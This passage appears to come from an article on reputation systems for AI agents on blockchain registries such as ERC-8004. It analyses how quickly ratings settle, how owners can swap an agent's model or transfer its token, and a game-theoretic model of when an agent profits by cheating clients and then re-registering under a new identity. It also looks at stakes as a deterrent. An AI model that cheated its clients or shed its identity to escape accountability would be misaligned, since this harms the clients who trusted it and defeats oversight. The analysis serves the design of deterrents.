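Reputations also have to settle faster than agents change, and judging by the registry, agents hardly change. Xiong and colleagues counted the agents whose owners had updated the registration link or other stored details, or replied to a review, more than a day after registration. The share was 3.1% on Base, 0.2% on Ethereum and almost zero on BNB Smart Chain.

But an owner can make the changes that matter most, such as switching an agent to another language model or rewriting its instructions, without updating the registry. In the online discussion of *ERC-8004*, an AI developer objected that an agent's identity does not include its model, even though the model can greatly affect its behavior. The reply was that services that depend on a particular model could have it validated, and that others could rely on reputation. This doesn't resolve the objection, because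 an agent may have earned its reputation with a previous model. Xiong and colleagues also found no working validation registry on the three networks.

Under Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, an owner can transfer an agent's token to someone else, and the agent's feedback stays attached. One participant in the discussion of *ERC-8004* complained that a buyer has no guarantee of getting the behaviour that earned the rating. Liu found that 1,816 of the first 10,000 agents changed hands within about two weeks. Probably few of these transfers were sales of established reputations, since 83% took place within a day and a half of the first registration. On Base, one platform registered almost 7,000 agents and passed nearly all of them on to separate addresses, so many early transfers may be platforms handing over newly registered agents.

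The feedback data allow a rough estimate of how long an agent would have to stay the same for its reputation to converge. The study covers about 14 weeks on Base. If rated agents there had been registered for half of that time on average, they received about one record every 12 days. Three relaxation times would then take about five weeks under public simple standing and more than three years under image scoring, even with overwriting.

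Many agents could plausibly go five weeks without a change of model or instructions, but not three years. OpenAI released GPT-4o little more than a year after GPT-3.5 Turbo, which judged refusals much more harshly. An agent that switched from the older model to the newer one would have started judging its partners differently long before an image-scoring population settled.

### When abandoning an identity pays

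An agent can also escape a bad reputation by starting again under a new identity. Gatta and colleagues work out when a self-interested agent would cheat its clients and then change identity.

In their model, reputation brings an agent an amount of business v in each period. An honest agent earns a fee f per unit of business. A cheat instead takes a share θ of what clients have entrusted to it, pays a cost k to return to the market and restarts with little reputation. Future earnings count less by a factor β per period. Leaving aside the cost of good work, cheating pays if

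θv − k + β·(value of the new identity) > fv + β·(value of the old identity).

A better reputation gives an agent more future business to lose by cheating, but it also leads clients to entrust the agent with more that it can steal. When reputations change very slowly and there are no stakes, a better reputation makes cheating more tempting if θ exceeds f/(1 − β), the total value of honest fees on one unit of business per period.

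For example, suppose the maximum business is 1 per period, with θ = 0.7, f = 0.06, k = 0.05 and β = 0.9, values that Gatta and colleagues use in their numerical examples. A new identity brings in 0.01. An honest agent at the maximum earns a total of 0.6, whereas a cheat gets 0.65 after paying to return, plus a little from its new identity. Under Gatta and colleagues' formula for slowly changing reputations, agents stay honest only when v is below 0.45, so the most trusted agents cheat. If β is 0.95, honest business at the maximum is worth 1.2 and cheating is never more profitable.

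A stake can change this. The agent deposits money in proportion to its business and loses the deposit if it cheats. If tying up the money costs 3% of the deposit per period, a stake of about 8% of business is enough to keep even the most trusted agent in the example honest. But a stake that small works only if the agent also has future earnings to lose. An operator that plans to retire the agent anyway considers only the current period's earnings, so deterring it takes a stake of 61% of business.

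Gatta and colleagues prove that a larger stake never improves an honest agent's service and may worsen it, because each unit of future business becomes less profitable. They suggest setting the stake no higher than deterrence requires. Paying interest on the stake would reduce the problem.

Their analysis also shows why false feedback and running averages are worse together than either is alone. Having to rebuild a reputation slowly makes cheating less attractive, but on Base five false records cost less than two cents. If a platform averages all past scores, a cheat may not even need a new identity, because an agent with 100 perfect scores and one zero still averages 99 out of 100. Gatta and colleagues find that cheating is generally more attractive when an agent can keep its identity and part of its reputation than when it has to start again.

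One proposal, *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, lets an agent link its identities on different blockchains to one main account. Penalties stay with that account even if the agent later unlinks the identity that incurred them. An operator could still avoid the penalties by opening a new main account, unless something ties accounts to a real person or company.

### What a closed platform could do differently

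The operator of a closed platform controls much of what ERC-8004 leaves to its users. It can log every transaction and accept feedback only from clients that took part in one. It can calculate a single rating and show it to everyone, which would amount to public assessment. If it also stores each client's rating at the time of the transaction, it can excuse a provider that refused a badly rated client. Platforms that show only a provider's average score would discard that information even if they had it.

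Centralised platforms can also control identity more easily. Gatta and colleagues note that they can require verified payment details or business credentials and exclude those who misbehave, which makes it harder to start again under a new identity. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) argues that an agent's identity should link its operator, its model or software version, its permitted tasks and evidence of its past behaviour. A platform could then give less weight to records from before a change of model, or start a new rating while keeping any penalties attached to the operator.

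Whether ratings would settle between such changes depends on how often the agents transact. Suppose each agent acts as provider ten times a day and the platform judges every transaction. If the latest verdict replaces the old one, three relaxation times take three transactions under public simple standing and about 100, or ten days, in a population of discriminators under image scoring. If each new verdict has a weight of 10%, simple standing takes three days and image scoring 100. With that weight, an operator that changes its agents' model every three months could rely on settled ratings for most of that time under simple standing, but under image scoring the model would change again before the ratings settled.
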